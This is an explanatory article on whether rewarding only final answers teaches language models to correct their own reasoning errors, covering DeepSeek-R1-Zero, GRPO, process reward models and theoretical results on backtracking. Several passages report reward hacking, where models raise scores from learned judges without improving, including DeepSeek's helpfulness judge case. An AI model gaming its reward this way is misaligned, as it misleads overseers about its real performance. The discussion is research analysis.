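# Does rewarding only the final answer teach language models to recover from their own errors?

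## The question and its terms

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics or programming problem, and some correct their mistakes as they go. A model may write several lines of algebra, then "wait", find a mistake in an earlier line and continue from there to a correct result. Interest in this ability, called error recovery, grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that came to check and revise its work although its training reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the output. Researchers disagree about how much such a reward teaches, and about whether a reward based on the reasoning itself would teach more.

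One side holds that rewarding only the final answer is enough. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically" in training. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, go further and conclude that practice at solving problems also builds the ability to judge individual steps, so a separate model for scoring steps may not be essential. A handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), states flatly that no such model is needed. DeepSeek also had a reason to avoid any learned scorer. Its report warns that in long training runs, models find ways to earn high scores from such scorers without reasoning any better, a failure known as reward hacking.

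Researchers on the other side want recovery rewarded explicitly, though they expect different benefits from it. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy for coding agents, which are models that edit and test software over many steps. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) report outputs up to 50% shorter from the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of competition problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, object that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning", and they reward a model for assessing its own proofs honestly.

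The two sides are partly answering different questions. A model that made large gains without step scores might still have done better with them, and one that improved when given credit for recovery may already have learned some recovery from the final-answer reward alone.

### How a model learns to reason in writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and everything it has written so far, and the software draws one. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, serves as working memory because the model can use a number it has written in any later line. In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete a wrong line, so the error remains in the text it uses to produce every later token. It can only correct the error by writing more text that overrides it, which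 is why the word "wait" has attracted so much attention.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero is built). Some developers add mid-training, which is more of the same prediction on selected material such as mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it on example texts, such as worked solutions, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples, this is called distillation. A distilled model that writes "wait" may simply have picked up the habit from those examples.

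In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so it needs no example texts. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. Zero-RL, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

The dispute is over what the reward should score. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, perhaps with a small addition for format. DeepSeek, for example, compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programs against test cases. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the choice between the two as a fundamental trade-off in reinforcement learning design. People cannot mark every step of every attempt, so developers usually train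 a process reward model (PRM) to do it. A recovery-aware reward gives explicit credit for noticing an error, correcting it, or judging one's own answer accurately.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers (16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and each answer i receives a reward r_i. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

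A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

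If three of the four answers had been correct, each of them would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. A correct answer therefore receives a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are correct.

*VeriGate* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of this scheme. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Within one answer, every step receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed. *DeepSeekMath* also described a process version, in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

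### One solution, three scores

Suppose the question is: a baker fills 6 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 95 rolls; how many are left? A model writes:

1. The baker made 6 × 24 rolls.
2. 6 × 24 = 124.
3. 124 − 95 = 29, so 29 rolls are left.
4. Wait, 6 × 20 is 120 and 6 × 4 is 24, so 6 × 24 is 144, not 124.
5. 144 − 95 = 49, so 49 rolls are left.

The final answer is right, so the outcome reward is 1. If the other three answers in the group were wrong, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.73 to every token in this response, including both the false "124" and the "wait".

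Computing the share of correct steps requires rules for judging the steps that follow a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong (error propagation), while a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right (error cessation). By these rules, steps 2 and 3 are wrong and the other three are right, so the share is 0.6. A solution with the correct multiplication from the start would need only three steps, all correct, and would score 1.0.

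Han and colleagues published values for a recovery-aware score. They add a second term to the ordinary reward for a correct final answer, and this term depends on what a revision did to the answer. Leaving format aside, an answer that is right the first time earns 1.0 in total, and one that is wrong and then corrected earns 0.9. The table applies the three scores to the baker's rolls.

| Solution | Final answer | Outcome reward | Share of correct steps | Recovery-aware reward |
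|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first time, no revision | 49 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Wrong product, then repaired (above) | 49 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Right product, slip in the last subtraction, no revision | 59 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.0 |
| Right answer, then "wait, 6 × 24 is 124" and a new answer | 29 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.5 |

Scoring by the share of correct steps ranks the repaired solution below one with no errors, which is perhaps defensible. But it also ranks the repaired solution below one with a wrong answer, and level with one in which the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. This score is a crude process reward, and developers often combine step scores with an outcome reward. But trained process reward models (PRMs) show a similar bias. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that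 the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%.

The example's score depends heavily on the labelling rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that any continuation of an erroneous solution is also erroneous, so only step 1 counts as correct and the score is 0.2. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first error, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous. A popular automatic method has the opposite fault of being too lenient. It has a model continue from each step several times and marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A model that can correct its own error will reach the right answer from step 2, so the method may well mark all five steps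 correct and give a score of 1.0. To prevent this, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a judge model to mark a step incorrect if later text had to correct a flaw in it.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe a PRM that accounts for repair. For each step, it estimates a "break" probability, that the step makes sound reasoning unsound, and a "repair" probability, that it makes unsound reasoning sound. The probability that the reasoning is sound after a step is the probability that it was sound before and the step did not break it, plus the probability that it was unsound before and the step repaired it. A perfect scorer of this kind would rate the steps in the example sound, unsound, unsound, sound, sound. The final score would equal that of a solution with no errors, but the scores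 at steps 2 and 3 would still be lower.

The reward values that Han and colleagues chose also penalize failed and needless revisions. A revision that leaves a wrong answer wrong earns −0.3, against 0 for leaving it alone, so revising a wrong answer raises the expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds one in four. A needless revision of a right answer cuts the total from 1.0 to 0.5. Even a model that repaired every error and never spoiled a right answer would maximize its expected reward by revising only when the chance that its first answer is wrong exceeds about 36%. These penalties are the reason to hope for shorter outputs, since under a pure outcome reward the same model would lose nothing by revising every time.

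A reward can be recovery-aware without giving credit for revision. Shao and colleagues weight the quality of a proof at 0.76 and the model's assessment of it at 0.24. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model accurately describes it as worthless, and nothing if the model claims it is fully correct.

### Noticing, returning and repairing

To recover from an error, a model must notice that something is wrong, return to a sound point, and continue from there to a correct result. "Notice" here means only that the model's text treats the earlier work as doubtful or mistaken; it implies nothing about experience. In the example, the model notices the error when it writes "wait" and recomputes the product, returns to the multiplication in step 2, and completes the repair in step 5.

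Each part of recovery can fail on its own. A model might write "wait, let me check", redo the subtraction 124 − 95, get 29 again and stop, even though the error was not in that line. Or it might return to the line with the error and compute another wrong value, 134. It therefore helps to distinguish recovery from behaviours that resemble it. Reflection is text in which a model re-examines what it has already written, whether or not anything changes. Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning, which may have been correct, and resuming from an earlier point. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a judge model labels steps that needlessly go back on sound work as "reversion". Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own step or answer is correct, and a model can judge well and still be unable to repair an error.

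Xu and colleagues similarly divided recovery in coding agents into triggering, diagnosis and corrective action, and measured each part separately. They collected 800 points at which an agent had gone wrong but could still recover, and placed differently trained versions of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, at each. A version trained first to imitate example recoveries and then on outcome reward alone diagnosed the fault correctly in 66.9% of cases. Its next actions followed the diagnosis in 58.6%, and it completed the whole sequence in 41.6%. They then changed only the written diagnosis, keeping the agent and its situation the same. Recovery succeeded 62.9% of the time with the agent's own diagnosis, 39.8% with none, and 25.6% with a fluent diagnosis that pointed the wrong way, so a misleading diagnosis was worse than none. These percentages may not carry over to mathematics, because software tests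 give coding agents outside evidence of failure that a model working alone on an arithmetic problem does not have.

### Three questions that are often run together

The statement that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves contains three separate claims, and they call for different evidence.

Researchers can test whether the behaviour appears by comparing transcripts from early and late in training and counting checks, reversals and words such as "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* reports a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Such counts do not distinguish checks that rescued an answer from checks of steps that were already correct.

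Testing whether the reward caused the behaviour requires comparing the trained model with the same model before training or with a copy trained on a different reward. GRPO trains on answers sampled from the model itself, so it cannot directly reinforce a check that never appears in a sample. Some tendency to check must come from pretraining, fine-tuning examples or chance variation in sampling before the reward can strengthen it. *DeepSeek-R1* credits pretrained models with "substantial potential for complex reasoning". An outcome reward may therefore mostly make an existing habit more frequent, which would still be useful but is a smaller claim than teaching a new skill.

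To tell whether reflection fixes errors, we need to know whether the answer was right before the reflection as well as after it. An outcome reward does little to ensure that reflection is useful, because a pointless "wait" in a correct solution receives the same advantage as one that led to a correction. Over many samples, pointless checks should gain nothing on average if they are equally common in right and wrong answers. If they are more common in right answers, training will make them more frequent even though they fix no errors.

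A model can reach 49 without fixing the flaws in its reasoning. Some studies, including *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), therefore report trace validity, which is whether the written steps are logically correct, separately from whether the answer is correct. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The five steps about the baker's rolls could end in a valid derivation and still be unfaithful if the model would have answered 49 whatever it had written after "wait".

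## What theory says about learning corrections from final-answer rewards

An outcome reward can teach error recovery only to the extent that recovery makes the final answer right more often. How much recovery helps depends on how good the model's first attempts are. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### One attempt and one check

Suppose a language model makes a first attempt at a question and then checks it once. The first attempt is right with probability p. The model flags a wrong attempt with probability q, and repairs a flagged one with probability r. It also overturns a right attempt with probability h. The final answer is right if the model was right and left its answer alone, or if it was wrong, flagged the error and repaired it. The overall success rate is therefore

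S = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)qr

The derivatives of S give the value of a small improvement in one ability while the others stay fixed:

dS/dq = (1 − p)r

dS/dp = 1 − h − qr

The table compares a model that is usually right at first with one that is usually wrong. Both have q = 0.3, r = 0.5 and h = 0.02.

| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, S | 0.814 | 0.399 |
| Change due to the check, S − p | +0.014 | +0.099 |
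| Value of better flagging, dS/dq | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Value of better first attempts, dS/dp | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Better error flagging increases the reward 3.5 times as much for the weaker model as for the stronger one. As first attempts improve, fewer errors remain to catch, so training rewards better flagging less, while it rewards a better first attempt as much as before. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8.

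A model that learns to flag more of its wrong answers will probably also overturn more of its right ones. Raising q by 10 percentage points improves accuracy only if h rises by less than 1.25 points at p = 0.8, or by less than about 11.7 points at p = 0.3. With the values of q, r and h in the table, the check lowers accuracy when p is above about 0.88. An outcome reward may therefore teach a model to leave its answers unchanged on questions it nearly always gets right.

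The benefit of better flagging also depends on repair, and vice versa, because the formula multiplies the two probabilities. Better flagging doesn't increase S if the model cannot repair anything (r = 0), and better repair doesn't increase it if the model never flags anything (q = 0), since dS/dr = (1 − p)q. A model that does neither therefore gets no training signal to learn either one. However, the calculation treats the four probabilities as separate, while in a real network they depend on the same weights, so practice that improves a model's arithmetic could raise both p and r.

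### Rare recoveries and small groups

The derivatives describe an average over unlimited samples, whereas GRPO learns from small groups. Suppose a model can solve a question only by recovering from an error, and it does so in 1% of its samples. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains at least one recovery is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, every answer is wrong and GRPO learns nothing from that question. A group would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including a recovery.

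When a single recovery does appear among 16 answers, its advantage is +3.87, so the signal is strong but rare. Training on many questions also helps. With 1,000 such questions, about 150 groups would contain a recovery on each pass through the data, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the rest. But in outcome-based training, a whole group is still most likely to fail on hard questions, where first attempts usually fail and recovery would help most.

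A recovery-aware reward could help by giving credit for partial recoveries. If the model flags its error in 10% of samples but completes the repair in only 1%, about 81% of groups contain a flag that such a reward could reinforce. But it would also reinforce flags that don't lead to a repair, unless it had some further condition.

### Why final answers may carry enough information

The main theoretical case for outcome rewards comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which analyses learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt, or trajectory, has H steps (the horizon). At each step, the learner is in some state and chooses an action using a rule called a policy. The records contain either a reward for every step (process supervision) or only the total reward (outcome supervision).

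The proposed method estimates the missing step rewards by regression. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards, added up over each attempt, come closest to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the estimates. The central theorem limits how far the estimated average reward of a policy can be from its true average reward:

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

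Here n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the records cover the policy's behaviour.

For a given error, the amount of data in this bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, H, so doubling H multiplies the data by eight. This is what it means for outcome supervision to be statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The bound rules out exponential growth, in which each additional step would multiply the data by a constant factor. The practical difference could still be large, since H³ is a million when H is 100.

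The result is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel. The regression might overrate one step by 0.5 and underrate another by 0.5, and still match every recorded total. A new policy that took only the overrated step would then look better than it was. The paper's Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma shows that this cannot happen on a large scale if the records cover the new policy's steps. The proof relies on the Markov property: what follows a state does not depend on how the learner reached it. If many recorded attempts pass through the same state, their earlier and later parts combine in many ways. The totals can all be accurate only if the errors accumulated before and after that state are each nearly the same in every attempt. States where these errors vary more widely must be rare in the records, and good coverage makes them rare under the new policy too.

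The lemma's guarantee applies only to the totals of the step scores. An estimated reward function could therefore assign a failure to the wrong step and still rank whole policies correctly. Such a function is good enough for choosing a policy that succeeds more often, but not for locating a model's errors.

#### Why coverage is the point in dispute

The coefficient C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts do. Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the new policy always makes the right choice. If the state is just the step number, C is 2, because half the recorded attempts make the right choice at each step. Comparing whole trajectories instead gives a coefficient of 1,024, because only one recorded attempt in 1,024 matches the new policy, but the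 theorem needs only the smaller coefficient.

Language models may not get this benefit. In ordinary generation, a state includes all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same state again. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* notes this when discussing direct preference optimization, a method that trains on ranked pairs of answers. At the token level, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories, so C would rise to 1,024 in the ten-step example. A network may do much better if it responds in the same way to texts that leave the same problem to solve, but the theorem does not establish that it will.

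Coverage matters even more for error recovery. If no recorded attempt contains a correction after a certain kind of mistake, C is infinite for a policy that makes such corrections, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy. Process supervision of the same records has the same problem, because the missing corrections can't be scored. The equivalence is therefore between two ways of scoring a given set of attempts. In live training, a different reward might still help by changing which attempts the model produces next.

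The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so both forms of supervision favour the same policy. Many process reward models instead penalize an invalid step even when the final answer is right, and the theorem does not compare that approach with rewarding correct answers.

#### An ideal step reward derived from outcomes

A second result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* concerns step rewards that developers derive from final answers by having a reference model continue from each intermediate step. Q(s, a) is the average final reward if the learner takes action a in state s and the reference model does the rest. V(s) is the average if the reference model also chooses the action. The advantage is the difference:

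A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This advantage can differ from step to step, unlike the one in GRPO. The sum of these advantages over an attempt equals, on average, the improvement in final reward over the reference model, so the policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes the final reward. The same is not true of Q, and the paper constructs a case in which using Q as the reward loses at least a third of the maximum score.

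A made-up example shows why. Suppose the reference model always takes route A, which succeeds 60% of the time. On route B it would always fail at the next step, but a better move there always succeeds. The Q-values on route A are 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 1.2. On route B with the better move they are 0 and 1, for a total of 1.0, so adding up Q-values ranks the worse route higher. The advantages are 0 and 0 on route A, and −0.6 and +1 on route B. Route B's total of +0.4 equals the improvement in the success rate, from 60% to 100%. Route B resembles recovery because the model reaches a position from which the reference model would fail, then succeeds by making a better move. The automatic labelling described in the previous section, which marks a step by whether continuations from it succeed, gives a rough estimate of Q.

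Outcome rewards can also produce step judgements more directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier that labels every step, but rewards it based only on its verdict about the whole solution.

### Where final-answer feedback is much weaker

The theorem about recorded attempts does not cover a learner that must gather its own data, as a model does in GRPO. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that case and reports both a positive and a negative result.

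The positive result depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible mix of data could cover everything the policies under consideration might do. When coverability is bounded and the candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly C·d·H³/ε² attempts, where C is the coverability coefficient, d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and H is the number of steps per attempt. This is within about a factor of H of a comparable bound for step rewards.

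Unlike GRPO, which samples from the current model, the algorithm deliberately tries policies that could turn out to be very good given the data so far. Chen and colleagues also show that a simpler approach, which first fits a reward model and then explores with it, can get stuck collecting useless data and never find a good policy.

The negative result uses a family of problems with only two steps. A learner given a reward after each step can find a near-optimal policy in about d²/ε² attempts, where d is now the number of dimensions in the reward function. A learner given only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, even to come within 0.1 of the best policy with probability 3/4. Ignoring constants, doubling d quadruples the first bound and squares the second.

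This exponential gap is consistent with the positive result, because the hard problems must have very large coverability or break another of that result's assumptions. Otherwise, the algorithm would solve them efficiently. Step rewards help on these problems because they reveal the mathematical structure of the reward function, which the total reward hides. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not that competition mathematics or programming is one of them.

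It is also unclear whether language models have low coverability. Suppose each of H steps offers two choices and the model's context keeps all earlier choices. The last step then has 2^H possible combinations of history and choice, and for each combination, some policy reaches it with certainty. No data distribution can give every combination a probability above 1 in 2^H, so the coverability coefficient is 2^H unless the set of policies is restricted. A pretrained model does restrict it, because it assigns almost no probability to most strings of text, but Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much this lowers the coefficient.

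*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for training a verifier rather than a problem-solver. For a chain of n steps, outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many labelled examples as process supervision, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This gap depends on a structural condition called chain non-redundancy. When developers cannot verify that condition, the paper's design rule treats the two kinds of supervision as equally efficient. These ratios are well within the polynomial factors of the earlier theorem, but a sevenfold saving could matter a great deal to anyone paying for labels.

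### The Diligent Learner

Unlike these results, *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) deals specifically with backtracking. It proposes the Diligent Learner, which extends a solution one step at a time. When the learner judges that the current attempt has failed, it names an earlier step and resumes from there. It must learn to return to the last step from which the solution can still succeed. In the baker's example in the previous section, that is the line that sets up 6 × 24, just before the false product.

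The theory assumes that the model has correct worked solutions to learn from and that a validator can reliably check a finished chain of reasoning. It also assumes that the model can learn two skills. The first is producing a sound next step from a sound partial solution with at least some fixed probability γ. The second is returning to the correct point after a sufficiently long failed line of reasoning.

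Under these assumptions, the learner needs only a limited amount of backtracking. Let T be the maximum solution length and δ a chosen error level. If the learner may try each step up to B = log(T/δ)/γ times, rounded up, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times. With γ = 0.5, T = 20 and δ = 0.05, B is 12, so the learner succeeds at least 80% of the time with at most 209 backtracks. Without backtracking, a model that had to get 18 successive steps right, each with probability 0.5, would succeed about once in 262,000 attempts.

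In the basic version of the proof, the model in this example may choose the wrong point to return to in at most about 0.06% of failed lines. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that the learner can fail to go back far enough much more often than this, because it then fails again and gets another chance, though this adds some backtracks. Going back too far must remain rare because it discards correct work. They also prove that a search method that always goes back one step needs exponentially many steps on one of their constructed problems.

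One proposed method teaches backtracking with supervised examples. Training begins with worked solutions that lack only their last step. The model proposes several endings. The correct ones become examples of finishing, and the wrong ones become examples of backtracking that explicitly show where to return. Training then moves the starting point earlier, one step at a time. Much of the information still comes from checking final answers.

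#### The argument against waiting for backtracking to emerge

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that GRPO could fail on problems their learner can solve. One example is a graph with two rows, where the learner must choose a starting row and then follow the free edges to the exit. Only one starting row has a path of free edges to the exit, and gradient training needs exponentially many steps to learn to calculate which one in advance. Following the free edges is easy, however, and at the far end the learner can easily tell whether its first choice was right. If it was wrong, a learner that can backtrack returns and tries the other row.

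A model without backtracking solves one such graph half the time. It solves 20 in a row about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 samples will almost certainly contain no success. Starting the training near the end of the solution produces some successes, but the reward then reinforces lucky first choices rather than backtracking. In terms of the earlier calculation, p stays near 0.5 while q and r are both close to zero, so the reward barely pushes the model to flag or repair anything. The paper argues that there is "no good reason to assume" backtracking would appear on its own under reinforcement learning. This argument is informal, whereas the paper proves that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions fails on this problem.

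They are also wary of a simple reward for backtracking. A step that differs from the worked solution may express the same idea in other words, and rewarding the model for abandoning such a step would teach it to discard correct work. A fixed reward for every return might also teach the model to give up too early. Their theory therefore gives more support to explicit training in where to return than to recovery-aware rewards in general. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a training method for small language models.

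### A proof that reinforcement learning can teach backtracking

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, also study paths through a graph but reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. Their graph has a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K links, and each link offers L parallel edges. The model chooses each move based only on its current edge and direction. It has no information about where the target is or which branches it has already tried. Initially, it gives every valid move an equal chance.

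They first consider supervised fine-tuning on the shortest paths to the target. The model learns to move forward reliably, but these paths contain no retreats, so its behaviour on the way back from a dead end does not change. At each link back past a junction, it has a 1/(L + 1) chance of continuing back. Otherwise it turns round and moves forward to the dead end again. They find that the expected search time is on the order of W·L^K.

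With reinforcement learning, the model learns to keep going forward on the way out and to keep going back after a dead end. Its search time is then of the order of W·K. In an experiment with W = 15 branches, K = 15 links per branch and L = 5 edges per link, the expected time fell to 900 moves, whereas L^K is about 30 billion. Much of the gap comes from the fine-tuned model's lack of memory, since a search program that stops it from repeating a directed move reduces its time to the order of W·K·L.

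Wei and Kim describe their setting as learning from outcome reward alone with a length penalty, but most of the learning signal comes from the penalty. An attempt ends only when the model reaches the target. As long as every valid move keeps some probability, the model gets there eventually, so all attempts earn the same reward for success and differ only in length. In effect, they prove that a length penalty teaches efficient backtracking when eventual success is certain. They expect a limit on the number of moves to have a similar effect but do not prove it.

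Their analysis also avoids the problem of rare samples. It averages exactly over all possible attempts instead of sampling small groups, and it keeps only the direction of each gradient, so training strengthens a rare move as quickly as a common one. The proof covers returning from a failed line of work but not noticing the mistake, because a dead end in the graph is obvious. A model that has written 6 × 24 = 124 must first notice the error.

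### How far the results conflict

In the theories of backtracking, polished solutions alone do not teach a model to backtrack. Wei and Kim prove that supervised fine-tuning works well in their graph if the examples come from the model trained by reinforcement learning, because those examples include backtracking. The Diligent Learner, also a supervised method, gets its examples of backtracking from the model's own failures.

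They disagree about reinforcement learning mainly because they start from different models. Wei and Kim's model already gives every valid retreat a reasonable probability, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's is fine-tuned on worked solutions that never return from the wrong row. If that fine-tuned model occasionally went back anyway, even a single two-row graph would produce some rewarded recoveries, and GRPO could make them more frequent. Without any recoveries, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. The positive result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also requires training on the right data.

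The equivalence theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* is compatible with both positions. With enough data, final answers suffice to identify recoveries from the wrong row as valuable, provided the recorded attempts include some. If there are none, adding step labels to those attempts would not make up for their absence. Chen and colleagues' exponential lower bound shows that step rewards can be far more informative than final-answer rewards during live exploration, though only for problems with a special structure.

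DeepSeek-R1-Zero and similar models therefore depend most on how often the base model already recovers from errors on the training questions. At a rate of 10%, about four in five groups of 16 answers would contain a recovery to reinforce. At 0.1%, fewer than one in sixty would.

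## What was seen in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its replications

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of a model that began checking its own work during training with an outcome reward. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token), and applied GRPO to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to the required format, in which tags separate the reasoning from the answer. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, but none to check or revise.

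Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After training, the most common of its 16 answers was right 86.7% of the time. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), gives results by difficulty for another problem set, MATH. Accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to recover from errors, because first attempts fail more often on hard problems, but it would also be expected if the model's first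 attempts had improved.

### The "aha moment" and the word counts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. *DeepSeek-R1* links this growth to more reflection and gives one example, which it calls an "aha moment", from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares the equation twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation.

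The example clearly shows reflection and backtracking, but it may not show error recovery. The algebra printed before the "wait" is correct, and the new attempt begins by squaring both sides in the same way. The example breaks off before the model gives an answer. Any mistake would be in the lines that DeepSeek left out.

DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts chose as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

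Some of these words are common in mathematics that involves no reflection. A model may "evaluate" an integral, or discard a root with "but x is positive". Longer responses also contain more of every word, and DeepSeek does not adjust the counts for length, so reflective words may have risen much less as a share of the text than in total.

That objection is weaker for "wait", which went from almost no use to frequent use. But the spikes came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and average response length jumped. The higher limit may have let the model finish second attempts that would previously have hit the old limit and received no reward. It could therefore explain the suddenness of the change as much as anything the model learned.

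### Why DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model

DeepSeek wanted to avoid reward hacking, as well as the extra computation and more complicated training process that retraining a reward model would involve. DeepSeek's supplement documents reward hacking in a different setting, where DeepSeek trained a model on scores from a learned judge of helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the model's performance on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces fell.

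DeepSeek tried process reward models and reports three difficulties. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, it is hard to label steps both accurately and in large numbers, and DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer. It found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and helpful in guiding a search, but judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited to justify the extra computation.

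This account explains a design decision but is weak evidence about which reward teaches recovery better. It contains no accuracy figures, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not mean the approach cannot work.

The supplement also compares GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that usually trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction becomes harder as the language model learns to reflect, because it may later revise or contradict what it has written. A process reward model that reads only the steps so far has a similar problem. In the example of the baker's rolls, it would have to score the wrong product before the language model had corrected it.

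### Why the argument rests on R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model released alongside R1-Zero, also checks and revises its work, but DeepSeek had trained it on examples of how to do so. The developers sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of questions and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the reasoning in a conversational style. The developers preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and they fine-tuned the base model on them before any reinforcement learning. A later round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning.

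DeepSeek warns that the vivid reasoning patterns in R1 "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". When R1 writes "wait", it may therefore be imitating the examples it was trained on. Most of the gain in mathematics did not require these examples, since R1-Zero, which was trained without them, scores 77.9% on AIME 2024 and R1 scores 79.8%. R1's full training process made a larger difference on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where R1-Zero scores 50.0% and R1 scores 65.9%.

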